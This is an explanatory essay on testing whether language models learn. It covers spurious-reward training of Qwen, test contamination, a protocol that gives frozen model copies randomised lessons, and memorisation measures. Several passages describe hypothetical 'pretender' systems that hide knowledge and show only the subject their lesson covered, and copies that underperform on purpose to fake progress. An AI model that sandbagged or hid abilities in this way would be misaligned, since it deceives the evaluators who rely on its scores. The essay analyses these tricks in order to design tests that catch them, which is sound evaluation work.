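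*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how these limits affect likely and less likely text. If a word starts with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the word is never pushed down but is sometimes pushed up, and it tends to become even more probable. If a word starts at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6. It can cross either one, so the upward and downward pushes roughly cancel. Training on random rewards can therefore strengthen a model's existing strong tendencies. Whether its score rises depends on how good those tendencies were.

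### Why Qwen improved and other models didn't

Shao and colleagues ran the same training on eight more models, and the random and incorrect rewards nearly always failed outside the Qwen family. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models improved little or got worse.

One difference was a habit that Shao and colleagues call *code reasoning*. In 65 percent of its answers to MATH-500, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a short Python program and then, with no means of running it, made up the output, often accurately. It got 60.9 percent of the problems right when it did this and 28.0 percent when it used only words. After training on random rewards, it used code in as many as 95.6 percent of its answers. On average across the different rewards, 58.3 percent of the gain in accuracy came from problems on which the model switched from words to code.

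The researchers then tried to bring out the habit without training. When they made the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4 to 64.4 percent. The same sentence cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 percent, because that model had no useful habit of this kind.

A prompt can raise a model's score even when it is irrelevant to the problem. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the Spurious Rewards team, put the dummy text that designers use to fill a blank page in front of each problem. Without any training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 19.4 points higher than with its standard prompt, almost as much as it gained from training with random rewards. The dummy text contains no mathematics, so this is a very pure case of elicitation.

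The starting score of 49.4 percent therefore understated what the model could do. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made this criticism of reinforcement learning papers more generally, starting with *Spurious Rewards*. They compared the scores in these papers with official or standardised scores for the same models, and argued that training should at least beat the improvement available from a better prompt alone. Wu and colleagues found the same weakness in their own replication. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse when they put each question in a chat format, and much of what looked like learning was the model recovering the score it could already get without that format.

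Code reasoning explains only part of the improvement. When Shao and colleagues gave no reward to answers containing Python, the format reward stopped helping. But the incorrect reward still worked as well as before on MATH-500, so training must have brought out something else too. They suggest that the model may have learned to repeat itself less.

### Remembered problems

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had seen the problems in the MATH-500 test. They gave models only the beginning of each problem and asked them to continue. Given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question as it appears in the test, which asks about 2²⁴ being a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Llama3.1-8B made up a different question.

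The table shows the share of problems that each model completed word for word after seeing the first 60 percent of the problem's text. AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions. The version of LiveMathBench that Wu and colleagues used came out in May 2025, after the models did.

| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
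| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first three rows are very hard to explain without contamination. Even a good mathematician can't guess the wording of a problem's second half. When given only the first 60 percent of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems, but to only 2 percent of those in LiveMathBench.

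Comparing old problems with new ones was already a familiar way to look for contamination. *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (Mitchell, 2023) describes an analysis in which GPT-4, whose training data ended in 2021, did substantially better on coding problems published before that year than on later ones. OpenAI had searched the training data for exact matches with the test questions, but Mitchell notes that such a search misses questions that are very similar.

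Wu and colleagues went a step further and repeated the training experiment on problems that nobody could have seen. Their program generated random sums from whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes, with a chosen number of steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these and kept 300 for testing. The answers often had long decimals, so a reward for exact answers would almost never have come. They gave partial credit instead. If a is the model's answer and b the right one, the reward was:

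r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

(They also added a tiny number to |b| to avoid dividing by zero.) An answer of 100.2 when the right one is 100 would earn about 0.9.

With correct rewards, the model improved steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most small gains, which shrank as the sums grew from five steps to ten. When Wu and colleagues rewarded the worse answers, performance collapsed. They concluded that the gains on MATH-500 came mainly from remembered problems, and that their result ruled out the rival explanation that Qwen is good enough at mathematics to benefit from almost any training.

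That second conclusion goes too far. Besides being new, the sums require different skills from competition problems. To solve a competition problem, a model has to understand it and choose a method, whereas a long sum mostly requires careful calculation. If random rewards help by making the model choose a better method more often, they would have little to improve in a sum. The partial credit also changed how the model was trained.

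Shao and colleagues happened to make a fairer comparison, using new problems of the same kind. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME problems. On the 2025 problems, written after the model's training data ended, the rewards other than ground truth changed its score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. This supports Wu and colleagues, though with some uncertainty, because each year's set has only 30 problems and one problem is worth 3.3 points.

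Shao and colleagues, however, observed that the model still solved familiar problems with changed numbers, which it could not have done by recalling stored answers. But it stopped using code when they rewrote the same problem as a different story, which suggests that it had stored methods along with the wording that triggers them.

Which account is right matters little to an examiner who wants to know whether a lesson taught anything, because a stored answer and a stored method are both prior knowledge. If a coin toss decides what the lesson teaches, the model can't have either beforehand.

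### Replies to the contamination explanation

Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, deny that clipping explains the gains. They agree that it makes a model's output more predictable under random rewards, but they find that predictability alone doesn't improve the answers. They argue instead that random training does less damage to a strong model, and is more likely to improve it, because the model gives fewer bad answers that could be rewarded. If a model gets 14 of 16 attempts right, a coin toss can wrongly reward at most two. They also argue that the gains extend beyond contaminated tests.

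Some evidence from a different reward fits their doubts about clipping. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) found that models improved when the reward depended only on the layout and length of their answers, and that they still improved with clipping switched off. That reward carries some information, so the result doesn't show what a random reward would do. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping from their random-reward training, performance rose in some runs and fell in others.

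*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes Qwen's gains to contamination and tries to locate the layers where training switches the model from reasoning to recall. One step in its method is open to question because it assumes that problems the model got wrong before training and right afterwards were leaked. Those improvements are what need explaining, and switching to a better method would also produce some of them.

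The most informative reply comes from Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They worked mainly with OLMo-2, whose developers publish saved versions from many points in its training. This let them compare the same model before and after it had picked up particular knowledge. They tested it on newly generated arithmetic problems, so it couldn't have memorised the answers.

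Early in pretraining, even correct rewards hardly helped. Later, correct rewards worked, but random ones still had little effect. Once the developers began *mid-training*, a stage that uses material carefully chosen for particular tasks, random rewards could also produce large gains. Contamination with the test problems can't explain this.

In one experiment, Mao and colleagues took two versions of a language model, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly after mid-training began. Each version wrote a set of answers, and the researchers assigned random rewards to them. They then trained each version on each set, so that both versions learned from the same answers and rewards. Each row of the table covers 16 runs.

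| Who wrote the answers | Who received the training | Score before | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| earlier version | earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| earlier version | later version | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| later version | earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| later version | later version | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from both sets, so the difference must come from how the two versions differed before this training. This is a problem for Chen and colleagues' account, at least as a complete explanation, because both versions were rewarded by chance for the same number of wrong answers.

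The best scores need careful reading, though. Random training seldom helped the version in the second row, but it helped greatly in one run. The 16 runs gained an average of 4.5 points, or 72 in total, and the best run accounted for 66.5 of those, leaving only about 5.5 points for the other 15 runs combined.

Mao and colleagues propose using such training to measure what they call *reachability*. For a model θ, it is the highest average score that any of a set of permitted training methods can achieve within a fixed budget:

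Reach(θ) = max over methods A of E[J(A(θ))]

Here J is the score on the task, and E is the average over the randomness of training. Subtracting the present score J(θ) gives the room for improvement. If the permitted methods use only random rewards, the reward can't have taught the model which answers are right, so the improvement has to come from the model and the questions. This is an attractive way to look for knowledge that a first test misses. But because the definition uses an average, the best of 16 runs will overstate the improvement. Choosing the best run by checking its answers also restores some of the information that the random rewards left out.

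In another experiment, they replaced the questions with meaningless strings of text but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. After training on random rewards, a mid-training version of OLMo-2 rose from 20.5 percent to 68.5 percent in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction too, the score stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and in Llama3.1-8B, even though random rewards had seemed to have almost no effect on the Llama family. Since the models had neither real problems nor meaningful rewards to learn from, the results suggest that the instruction prompted them to use what they already knew.

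*Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, considers the dispute unresolved because the studies differ in their prompts, models and clipping. But it finds agreement that a test older than the model can make almost any reward look useful.

### Gains that survive these checks

These findings don't rule out that language models can learn from examples or rewards. Large models that follow flipped labels are using information from the prompt that contradicts their prior knowledge. If they were only recognizing what they already knew, they would have given the opposite answers.

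Correct rewards also have effects that random ones don't. On the new sums, training with correct rewards took Qwen2.5-Math-7B beyond the best of 16 attempts that Wu and colleagues recorded before training. This is good evidence that the training did more than elicit existing ability, although more attempts might have produced a better one, as with Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's medical codes. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct didn't get past its best of 16. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the OLMo models gained significantly only from correct rewards, and on the 2025 AIME problems correct rewards had a clear advantage for Qwen as well.

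Qwen's use of code supports the same conclusion. When Qwen was trained with correct rewards, this rose sharply, then declined as the model became better at solving problems in words. Shao and colleagues take the decline as a sign that the model was by then learning something real.

The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with a useless reward as a routine control. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, subtracting the random-reward gain from the 29.1-point correct-reward gain leaves 7.7 points. Those 7.7 points may not all be real learning, since correct rewards may also be better at drawing out old knowledge. Mao and colleagues give an example of how much results can depend on the starting model even when the rewards are correct. Two versions of OLMo-2 both scored 3.5 percent on new arithmetic problems, and after the same training their best runs reached 8.5 and 55 percent.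 The second version may have started with more knowledge that the initial test didn't detect.

Spoiling the lesson works as a control because these models weren't hiding anything. A program that pretends not to know French could defeat it by detecting shuffled translations in the lesson and then failing the second quiz, as an honest beginner would. Arbitrary labels and newly made problems are harder to get around because the program can't know the answers beforehand.

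## The proposed remedy: one base and a different lesson for each copy

When one program takes one lesson, the examiner can't tell what it would have scored without the lesson. The proposed remedy is to copy the program, teach each copy a different lesson, and test every copy on the material from all the lessons. Suppose the copy that took a French lesson passes the French quiz and fails the German one, while the copy that took a German lesson does the reverse. Each lesson has evidently made a difference, but whether the copies really learned depends on what the lessons contain.

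The program that the examiner duplicates is the *base*. The protocol has six steps:

1. Freeze the base, so that nobody can change its code or parameters.
2. Write the lessons and the questions that go with them.
3. Make the copies and assign the lessons to them at random.
4. Teach each copy its own lesson.
5. Test every copy on the material from all the lessons.
6. For each set of material, compare the copy that studied it with the copies that studied something else.

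The order matters because a designer who has the lessons before the freeze can put the answers into the base, or the answers can get in by accident with the rest of the training data. To prove that nobody has changed the base since the freeze, the examiner can publish a fingerprint of the frozen files, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from their contents. Changing even one parameter would change the string.

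Hawkins (2025), in *Improving AGI Evaluation*, calls the separation of training data from test data the primary principle of evaluation in data science. He says researchers break it by building training sets aimed at a particular benchmark, making simple coding mistakes, or consulting the test data so often that the results stop meaning much. He proposes using only training data older than the work the system has to produce. Writing the lessons after the freeze achieves the same separation, since the base can't contain something that didn't exist when its training ended. But each lesson works only once, because after the examiner uses it, it may turn up in the next base.

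Other proposals rely on keeping the test's content from the designer. *The flawed Turing test*, a forum post, tells a parable about a visitor to a school whose pupils give impressive answers about eighteenth-century France, prime numbers and Mozart. The visitor then learns that the principal expected these questions and that the school has taught nothing else for three years. The post contrasts this with giving the Turing test to a system built to track rats across a city. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes a version of the Turing test in which the judge can design any experience without revealing it in advance. But an unexpected question still measures only what the system can do at one moment, while the remedy also varies what each copy has had the chance to learn.

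### The same learner with and without the lesson

To measure a lesson's effect on a learner, an examiner would need the learner's score after the lesson and the score the same learner would have got at the same time without it. A person who has taken the lesson can't supply the second score. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, faced this problem when measuring how well language models memorise individual pieces of their training text. They define memorisation as the model's performance on a piece of text after training on it, minus what its performance would have been without that training. A single training run gives only the first number.

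Other researchers had estimated the missing number by training a model many times on different subsets of the data. Lesci and colleagues object that the resulting estimate describes an architecture (the general design of a model) rather than any particular model, because it averages over runs that may differ in their starting parameters and data order. They instead take the change in performance on text the model trained on and subtract the change over the same period on text it didn't train on. This gives the right answer on average only if performance on both sets of text would have changed by the same amount without that training.

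A frozen base makes the comparison much more direct because the copies share their whole history up to the lesson. According to Bieger and colleagues, a system's performance on a task depends on the parts of the system that never change and on its knowledge, which in turn depends on what it started with and what it has experienced since. Two copies of one base have the same fixed parts and starting knowledge, so the examiner can vary their experience while keeping the other factors the same.

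*Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) distinguishes copies that differ in their training data from copies that differ in their learning algorithm. The remedy requires copies that differ only in their training data. If one copy also learned by a different method, the examiner couldn't tell whether the lesson or the method had produced the difference in scores.

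The closest human equivalent is an experiment on identical twins. Lancaster University's *Co-twin method* describes a design in which one twin gets regular practice in some ability and the other gets none. The psychologists Arnold Gesell and Myrtle McGraw used it before the Second World War. Science News' *From the January 19, 1935, issue* (1935) describes twin baby girls, Florie and Margie, who looked so alike that their parents sometimes confused them. McGraw trained Florie in physical stunts. Margie, who had no special training and only restricted activities, couldn't do any of them, although she had plenty of opportunity to try.

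McGraw's most famous twins were Johnny and Jimmy Woods. According to Dennis, who studied the press coverage of the experiment from 1933 to 1942, Johnny's early lead over his untrained brother attracted heavy publicity, but the differences in their movement skills later turned out not to be so great. The comparison weakens with time because an untrained child keeps growing and practising, whereas a stored copy of a program doesn't change until somebody runs it. Lancaster University notes that the original twin method would not get ethical approval today, but an examiner can make as many copies of a program as the budget allows.

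Medical researchers also compare a person with himself in crossover trials, where each patient gets both treatments in random order. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with ten participants. The measurement was on average 9.6 points higher under treatment A than under treatment B among the five who started with A, and 7.8 points higher among the five who started with B. The average of the two, 8.7 points, is the estimated difference between the treatments.

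The main danger is that the first treatment may still be working when the second begins. Researchers often leave a gap between the two, but *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* warns that withdrawing treatment can harm participants. Only 34 of the 83 glaucoma trials that Li and colleagues reviewed reported such a gap. They also say that the design is unsuitable when the first treatment has a permanent effect, as a vaccine does. A lesson is more like a vaccine than a short-acting drug, because a student of French won't forget everything in any gap of reasonable length. With software, the examiner can give each lesson to a fresh copy of the base, so nothing carries over from an earlier lesson.

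### The crossover formula

The remedy borrows from these trials the idea of balancing two comparisons. Copy 1 studies material A and copy 2 studies material B, and both take both quizzes. If Y₁(A) is copy 1's score on A, and so on, then the effect of the lessons is:

L = ½ × [(Y₁(A) − Y₂(A)) + (Y₂(B) − Y₁(B))]

L is the average advantage of having studied the material. Suppose copy 1 scores 80 on A and 30 on B, while copy 2 scores 35 on A and 75 on B. Each copy beats the other by 45 points on the material it studied, so L is 45.

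Both comparisons are necessary. The gap between copy 1's scores of 80 and 30 might only mean that quiz B is harder. The gap between the copies' scores on A might only mean that copy 1's training went better, since training usually involves some chance, such as the order of the examples. The formula corrects for both. If quiz A were ten points easier, both copies would score ten points more on it and the difference between them would stay the same. If copy 1 were five points better at everything, its lead on A would grow by five, copy 2's lead on B would shrink by five, and L would not change.

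This also removes some elicitation, such as the points that Qwen regained as it got used to an unfamiliar question format. If both lessons use the same format, both copies should get used to it and score higher on both quizzes. L then excludes this improvement, which a comparison with an untaught copy would have counted as learning. L still includes elicitation that is specific to one subject. If a French lesson makes a copy use some French that it learned in pretraining but did not readily use, that copy will gain an advantage only on the French quiz.

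The same idea works with more than two copies. The examiner puts the scores in a grid, with a row for each copy and a column for each lesson's material. L is the copies' average score on their own lessons minus their average score on the others. In the two-copy example, this gives 77.5 − 32.5 = 45, as before.

Random assignment lets the examiner calculate how often luck alone would produce such a result. If the lessons have no effect, each copy would give the same answers whichever lesson it got, so the real assignment is no more likely than any other to produce the highest L. The examiner can calculate L for every possible assignment and see where the real one ranks. Two copies allow only two assignments, so the real one would come first half the time by luck. Five copies allow 120 assignments. Eight allow 40,320, so luck is a very poor explanation if the real one gives the highest L.

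L can still mislead an examiner about how much a copy learned. Bieger and colleagues point out that many machine-learning systems lose old abilities when they learn new tasks, sometimes severely. Suppose the base scores 50 on both quizzes, and after the lessons each copy scores 60 on its own material and 30 on the other copy's. L is then 30, but only 10 of those points come from improvement and the other 20 from forgetting.

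Learning that carries over from one subject to the other has the opposite effect. Suppose one copy is taught Spanish and the other Portuguese, and the base scores 30 in each language. After the lessons, each copy scores 80 in the language it was taught and 70 in the other. L is only 10, even though every score has risen by at least 40 points. The formula measures only what was specific to each lesson, so it leaves out whatever both lessons taught, which may be the more valuable part. The examiner can detect both problems by also testing a copy that had no lesson, or one that had a lesson in the same format on an unrelated subject.

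### A pretender that reads its lesson first

L separates an honest learner from some kinds of pretender. The table shows four possible bases. For each base, copy 1 takes lesson A and copy 2 takes lesson B.

| The base | Copy 1 on A and B | Copy 2 on A and B | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| knows little of either subject and learns from its lesson | 80 and 30 | 35 and 75 | 45 |
| knows both subjects and shows it | 90 and 90 | 90 and 90 | 0 |
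| knows both subjects and hides them until it has had any lesson at all | 90 and 90 | 90 and 90 | 0 |
| knows both subjects and shows only the one that its lesson covered | 80 and 30 | 35 and 75 | 45 |

The system in the second row gets 0 because the lessons taught it nothing that affected its scores. It may still be a good learner, and the examiner would need to teach it something else to find out.

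The third row shows a pretender that the remedy catches. It might start answering properly after a fixed number of questions, or after anything that looks like teaching. Two scores from a single French quiz would make it look as if it had learned French. But if a copy that studied only German also passes the French quiz, the examiner can see that the French lesson wasn't needed.

The pretender in the last row avoids this mistake. Its designer gives the base a rule to work out what the lesson is about, answer questions on that subject well and answer the rest like a beginner. Both copies contain this rule and use it to work out from their own lessons what to reveal, so the designer doesn't need to know which copy will get which lesson, and the copies don't need to communicate. Assigning the lessons at random or adding more copies makes no difference to this program, as long as the base already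 knows all the subjects. A large language model could know thousands of subjects.

The earlier French program did much the same when it withheld "grenouille" because the lesson had left it out. Varying the lessons forces a program that pretends to learn to at least withhold whatever its own lesson left out. This is some progress, but a designer who knows about the test can easily build a program that does this.

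The cause of the failure is clearer if each score is again written as K − H, the number of questions the copy could answer minus the number it deliberately gets wrong. The advantage of a copy that studied some material over a copy that didn't is:

(K studied − K not studied) + (H not studied − H studied)

L averages this over the two subjects. For the honest learner, the 45 points come from the first bracket, since studying gave each copy knowledge that the other lacked. For the pretender, the first bracket is zero and the 45 points come from the second, because each copy hides more of the subject it didn't study.

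In both cases the lesson caused the higher score. Without lesson A, copy 1 of the pretender would have kept hiding what it knew about A. So comparing copies solves the causal problem in the twin studies and the medical trials, but it still gives the wrong answer about learning, because lesson A taught the copy nothing new.

### Lessons drawn at random

A copy can't hide more right answers than it has. If the copies have no information about the material before the lesson, they have no right answers to hide, so the second bracket must be zero. The examiner can ensure this by choosing the material at random after freezing the base.

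Suppose the examiner invents 100 words and randomly gives each word one of four meanings: water, stone, bird or fire. A separate random draw for the same words produces a different table of meanings for the other copy. Picking one of four meanings takes two bits, so each table holds 200 bits. There are 4¹⁰⁰ possible tables, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰.

A copy that hasn't seen a table has one chance in four of getting each word right, no matter how much it knows about real languages or how it chooses its answers. On average it will get 25 of the 100 words right, with a standard deviation of √(100 × ¼ × ¾), or about 4.3. A score of 60 is about 8 standard deviations above that average, and a guesser would reach it about once in 7.5 trillion attempts.

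The same limit applies to a copy trying to deceive the examiner. It can't aim for a score below 25 on a table it hasn't seen, because it would have to know the right answers to avoid them. It could leave answers blank, so the examiner should fill any blanks with random guesses. Using the same words in both tables also helps, because each copy then answers a single quiz, which the examiner marks against both tables. The copy has no separate set of unfamiliar questions on which it could pretend to be ignorant.

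If each copy gets 60 on its own table and about 25 on the other, L is about 35, and hiding can't explain any of it.

Wang (2022) argues in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* that intelligence is closer to the rate at which a system's score rises than to the score itself, and that nobody can estimate this rate from a final score without knowing the starting score. A random table also deals with this difficulty, because the examiner knows that the starting score averages 25 for every program, whatever its designer put into it.

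The examiner can also work out how much information a score of 60 requires. A copy that remembered 47 words and guessed the rest would average about 60, and 47 words hold 94 bits. A cleverer program could manage with less. Its designer might store a huge number of tables in the base and have each copy use the lesson only to find the stored table that fits best. A stored table would match a random table on 60 or more words about once in 7.5 trillion cases, so the designer would need at least 7.5 trillion tables to reach 60 reliably. Picking out one of that many takes about 43 bits, which have to come from the lesson, so even a copy with prepared answers would have to do some real learning.

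The argument depends on the draw being unpredictable. Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a formula, and *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the output therefore has a deterministic structure. A designer who knew the formula and its starting number could put both into the base, and an untaught copy could then reconstruct the tables. The examiner can avoid this by using dice or another physical source of chance.

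The copies must also get no outside help. Wu (2015), in *The Computational Principles of Learning Ability*, imagines an online translator that has been running since the start of the millennium. It can now translate "selfies" into Chinese, although the word didn't exist when the system began. This doesn't prove that the translator learned the word, because people may have been updating a dictionary connected to it. Similarly, a designer with access to a copy during the test could send it the answers. The examiner should therefore run the copies on a machine with no outside connection.

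Random tables prevent a system from exaggerating what it learned from a lesson, but they don't prevent it from doing badly on purpose. A copy might memorise the whole table and then answer at random, so a score of 25 doesn't prove that it can't learn. A system could also do badly on purpose with its first few tables and well with later ones, so that it seems to be getting better at learning. Each high score would still show that the copy took information from that lesson, but the improvement from one lesson to the next could be fake.

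### Storing a lesson and generalising from it

A program of a few lines could save the table to a file, look up each word and score 100. This counts as real learning, but few people would call it understanding, and the quiz can't distinguish it from anything more impressive. Knowing the meanings of 99 words doesn't help anyone work out the hundredth, so even a brilliant student would have to guess the meaning of a word the lesson left out.

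How the examiner gives the lesson affects even this modest result. If the table is still in the prompt when a language model answers, the model only has to find the right line. After fine-tuning, it has to answer without seeing the table. Both are real learning, but an examiner who reports one as the other will misrepresent what the system remembers.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* uses Block's machine to examine the same distinction, and proposes a measure of intelligence that tends towards zero for a system that only memorises. Memorisation is enough for a list of 100 words, so to find out whether a copy can do more, the examiner has to ask about cases that weren't in the lesson, and the lesson has to contain a pattern that covers them.

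Suppose each invented word combines one of ten beginnings, each standing for a different colour, with one of ten endings, each standing for a different animal. This makes 100 words, with meanings such as "red fox" and "blue owl". After the freeze, the examiner randomly assigns the colours to the beginnings and the animals to the endings, which can be done in about 1.3 × 10¹³ ways. The lesson gives the meanings of 60 words, including every beginning and every ending, and the quiz covers all 100.

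A copy that only stored the 60 examples would have to guess the other 40 and, with 100 possible meanings for each word, would get fewer than one right on average. A copy that worked out the meaning of each part could get all 40. The other copy studies the same words with a different random code, so the examiner can calculate L separately for the taught words and the words left out. If L is high for the taught words and close to zero for the rest, the copy stored the lesson without generalising from it. If L is high for both, the copy must have used the pattern, because the lesson didn't include the meanings of the left-out words.

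The missing words are still very similar to the ones in the lesson. Hawkins suggests a much harder test, in which the training data leaves out a whole subject in one language and the system has to write a textbook on that subject in that language, using what it learned in other languages. A test can show generalisation only as far as its questions move away from the lesson, so one good result can't establish how far a system can generalise. Examiners also need to choose rule-based lessons carefully, because a base may already have learned a rule that the examiner believes is new.

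To judge whether a system understands a phenomenon, Bieger and colleagues would check whether it can predict the phenomenon, achieve goals that involve it, explain it and recreate it. They say that none of these abilities is sufficient alone. In the invented language, translating a missing word is a kind of prediction. The examiner could also ask the copy to say what each beginning means, make up the word for a green horse, or use the language to direct someone to the right animal in a picture. A copy that can translate but fails these tasks has probably learned something narrower than the language.

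Even a copy that succeeds at all of them may already have had the necessary skill. Language models see many compound words in pretraining, so they already know to split a word into parts, even when the parts are new. Because the code was drawn at random, the copy must have learned it from the lesson. To find out whether the lesson also taught it how to look for such codes, the examiner would need a base that had never seen a compound word.

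## What experiments with differently trained copies have measured

Machine-learning researchers already train large numbers of near-identical models on different data. Most wanted to know how much of their training data models memorise, because a model that has memorised private emails might reproduce them for a stranger. None of them set out to measure intelligence, but measuring memorisation required them to estimate how well a model would have done without a particular piece of training. An examiner who wants to measure learning needs the same estimate.

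### Training with and without one example

Suppose a photograph of a wolf carries the label "bee" by mistake. A model that learned only from the other photographs will call it a wolf, so a model that answers "bee" has almost certainly memorised this one. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured such memorisation with a score. For a training example x, it is:

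mem(x) = E[M(x) | trained with x] − E[M(x) | trained without x]

M(x) is the model's performance on x, which here is 1 if the model gives the label in the dataset and 0 if it doesn't. E is the average over many models, which differ in the rest of their training data and in the randomness of training.

Removing one image at a time from a dataset of 50,000 would take millions of training runs to get reasonably precise scores. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70 percent of the images, so that every model contributed to every image's score. Of 2,000 such models, about 1,400 will have trained on any given image and about 600 won't. If 1,330 of the 1,400 give its label (95 percent) and 210 of the 600 do (35 percent), the image's score is 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60, with a standard error of about 0.02.

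In ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, about 32 percent of the training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Models trained without these images were about 3.4 percentage points less accurate on new photographs, while models trained without the same number of randomly chosen images were about 2.6 points less accurate. The memorised images were useful because many were unusual examples of their category, and memorising one could help with a similar photograph in the test. Feldman and Zhang found 1,298 test images in ImageNet for which exactly one training image made a substantial difference. Memorising a single example can therefore help a model with a new one, even if the model has learned no general rule.

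Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied the same formula to text, with M(x) as the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a document that the model predicts correctly from the preceding tokens. They trained 400 models on each of three text collections. Each model had about 112 million parameters and was trained on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents.

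The formula subtracts whatever a model could have learned from other texts, which makes it useful to an examiner. An old news report printed in capital letters scored 0.65, and an article about a Texas pupil's suspension scored 0.28. A notice about trading in one company's stock options scored only 0.04, because the models trained without it had seen almost the same notice about other companies.

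A low score, though, can mean either that models hardly needed to train on a document or that they could hardly learn it. In the first case, models might predict 92 percent of the document with training on it and 90 percent without. In the second, the figures might be 12 and 10 percent. Both documents would score 0.02, so an examiner should always report the two averages along with the difference.

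Zhang and colleagues also measured how much training on one document helps a model with a different one. When the second document was nearly the same news report on another website, the gain was 0.12, compared with 0.17 for the training document. When two websites reported a recall of turkey meat in different words, the gain was 0.04 for the second report and 0.21 for the one used in training. These models evidently learned the wording of the reports much better than their content. They were small even for 2021, and the researchers expected that more capable models might apply information from one document to another that shared none of its wording.

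### Ranking a secret among its rivals

A researcher can get a comparison from a single model by choosing the training text at random. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, drew a random nine-digit number, put the sentence "The random number is 281265017" into a collection of financial news and trained a small language model on the result. They then ranked all the possible numbers by the probability the model gave them. The 999,999,999 numbers they could have drawn instead served as the control.

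They call their measure *exposure*:

exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank

|R| is the number of possible secrets, here a billion. If the inserted number ranks first, its exposure is about 29.9 bits, the maximum. At rank 1,000 it is about 19.9, and at rank 500 million, in the middle of the list, it is 1. The inserted number came first. The runner-up, which differed from it by one digit, was about 15 times less probable.

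An ordinary quiz could have missed this, because the model's most probable first digit was 0 and the number began with 2. A user who let the model complete the sentence with its most probable digits would have got a wrong answer. Exposure would also detect a copy that learned the material and then answered badly on purpose, unless its designer had tampered with the probabilities too. A designer can't easily fake a high exposure, because a random number that the model has never seen will reach 20 bits only about once in a million draws.

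How well a model memorised a secret inserted in its training text depended heavily on how often the secret was repeated and how much other text there was. In a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, one insertion made the secret about 1,000 times likelier than chance, and after four the model had memorised it completely. Google's Smart Compose, which suggests ways to finish sentences in emails, was trained on about a billion sequences, and even a secret inserted 10,000 times had an exposure of only 10 bits.

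Training settings also mattered. Carlini and colleagues trained many versions of one language model with the same secret inserted five times, and found that versions with similar general performance could differ enormously in exposure. An examiner comparing two bases therefore has to decide whether to train both in the same way or let each developer choose the best settings. Training both in the same way may favour one base by accident, while letting developers choose measures their skill along with the program's.

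*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) measures the exposure of secrets in a fine-tuned model. It compares this model with the original to see whether fine-tuning improved performance on the task, and with a model fine-tuned without the secrets to see what changed because of them. Because exposure is based on how the secret ranks among the possible secrets, it can pick up slight memorisation even when the model never produces the secret in its answers. But the maximum exposure depends on the number of possible secrets, so 10 bits is the highest possible score with 1,024 candidates and a low one with a billion.

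### Counting memorised information in bits

A model can also complete a training text without having memorised it. A model that gives all 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰ may have stored the answer or worked it out by multiplying. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate the two with a *reference model*, which represents what a model could know about such text in general.

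Morris and colleagues start from the fact that a model can compress text that it predicts well. A text with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode. If a sentence takes 40 bits with the reference model and 25 with the model under study, the model under study has memorised 15 bits about that sentence. If it needs 40 bits or more, they count nothing as memorised. A reference model that can multiply would need very few bits to encode the value of 2¹⁰⁰, so there would be little left to memorise.

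Researchers measured how much a model can hold by training it on random sequences, which leave nothing to generalise. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, or 11 bits per token, so it contained 704 bits. As the researchers added sequences, the amount stored rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 sequences. Models of different sizes stored about 3.6 bits per parameter.

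That figure varies between experiments. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with random labels in which capacity grew by only about 0.78 bits per parameter. It describes its maxima as amounts the models achieved rather than upper limits. Even at the lower rate, a model with a billion parameters could hold about 780 million bits, so a list of 100 invented words would take up almost none of its capacity.

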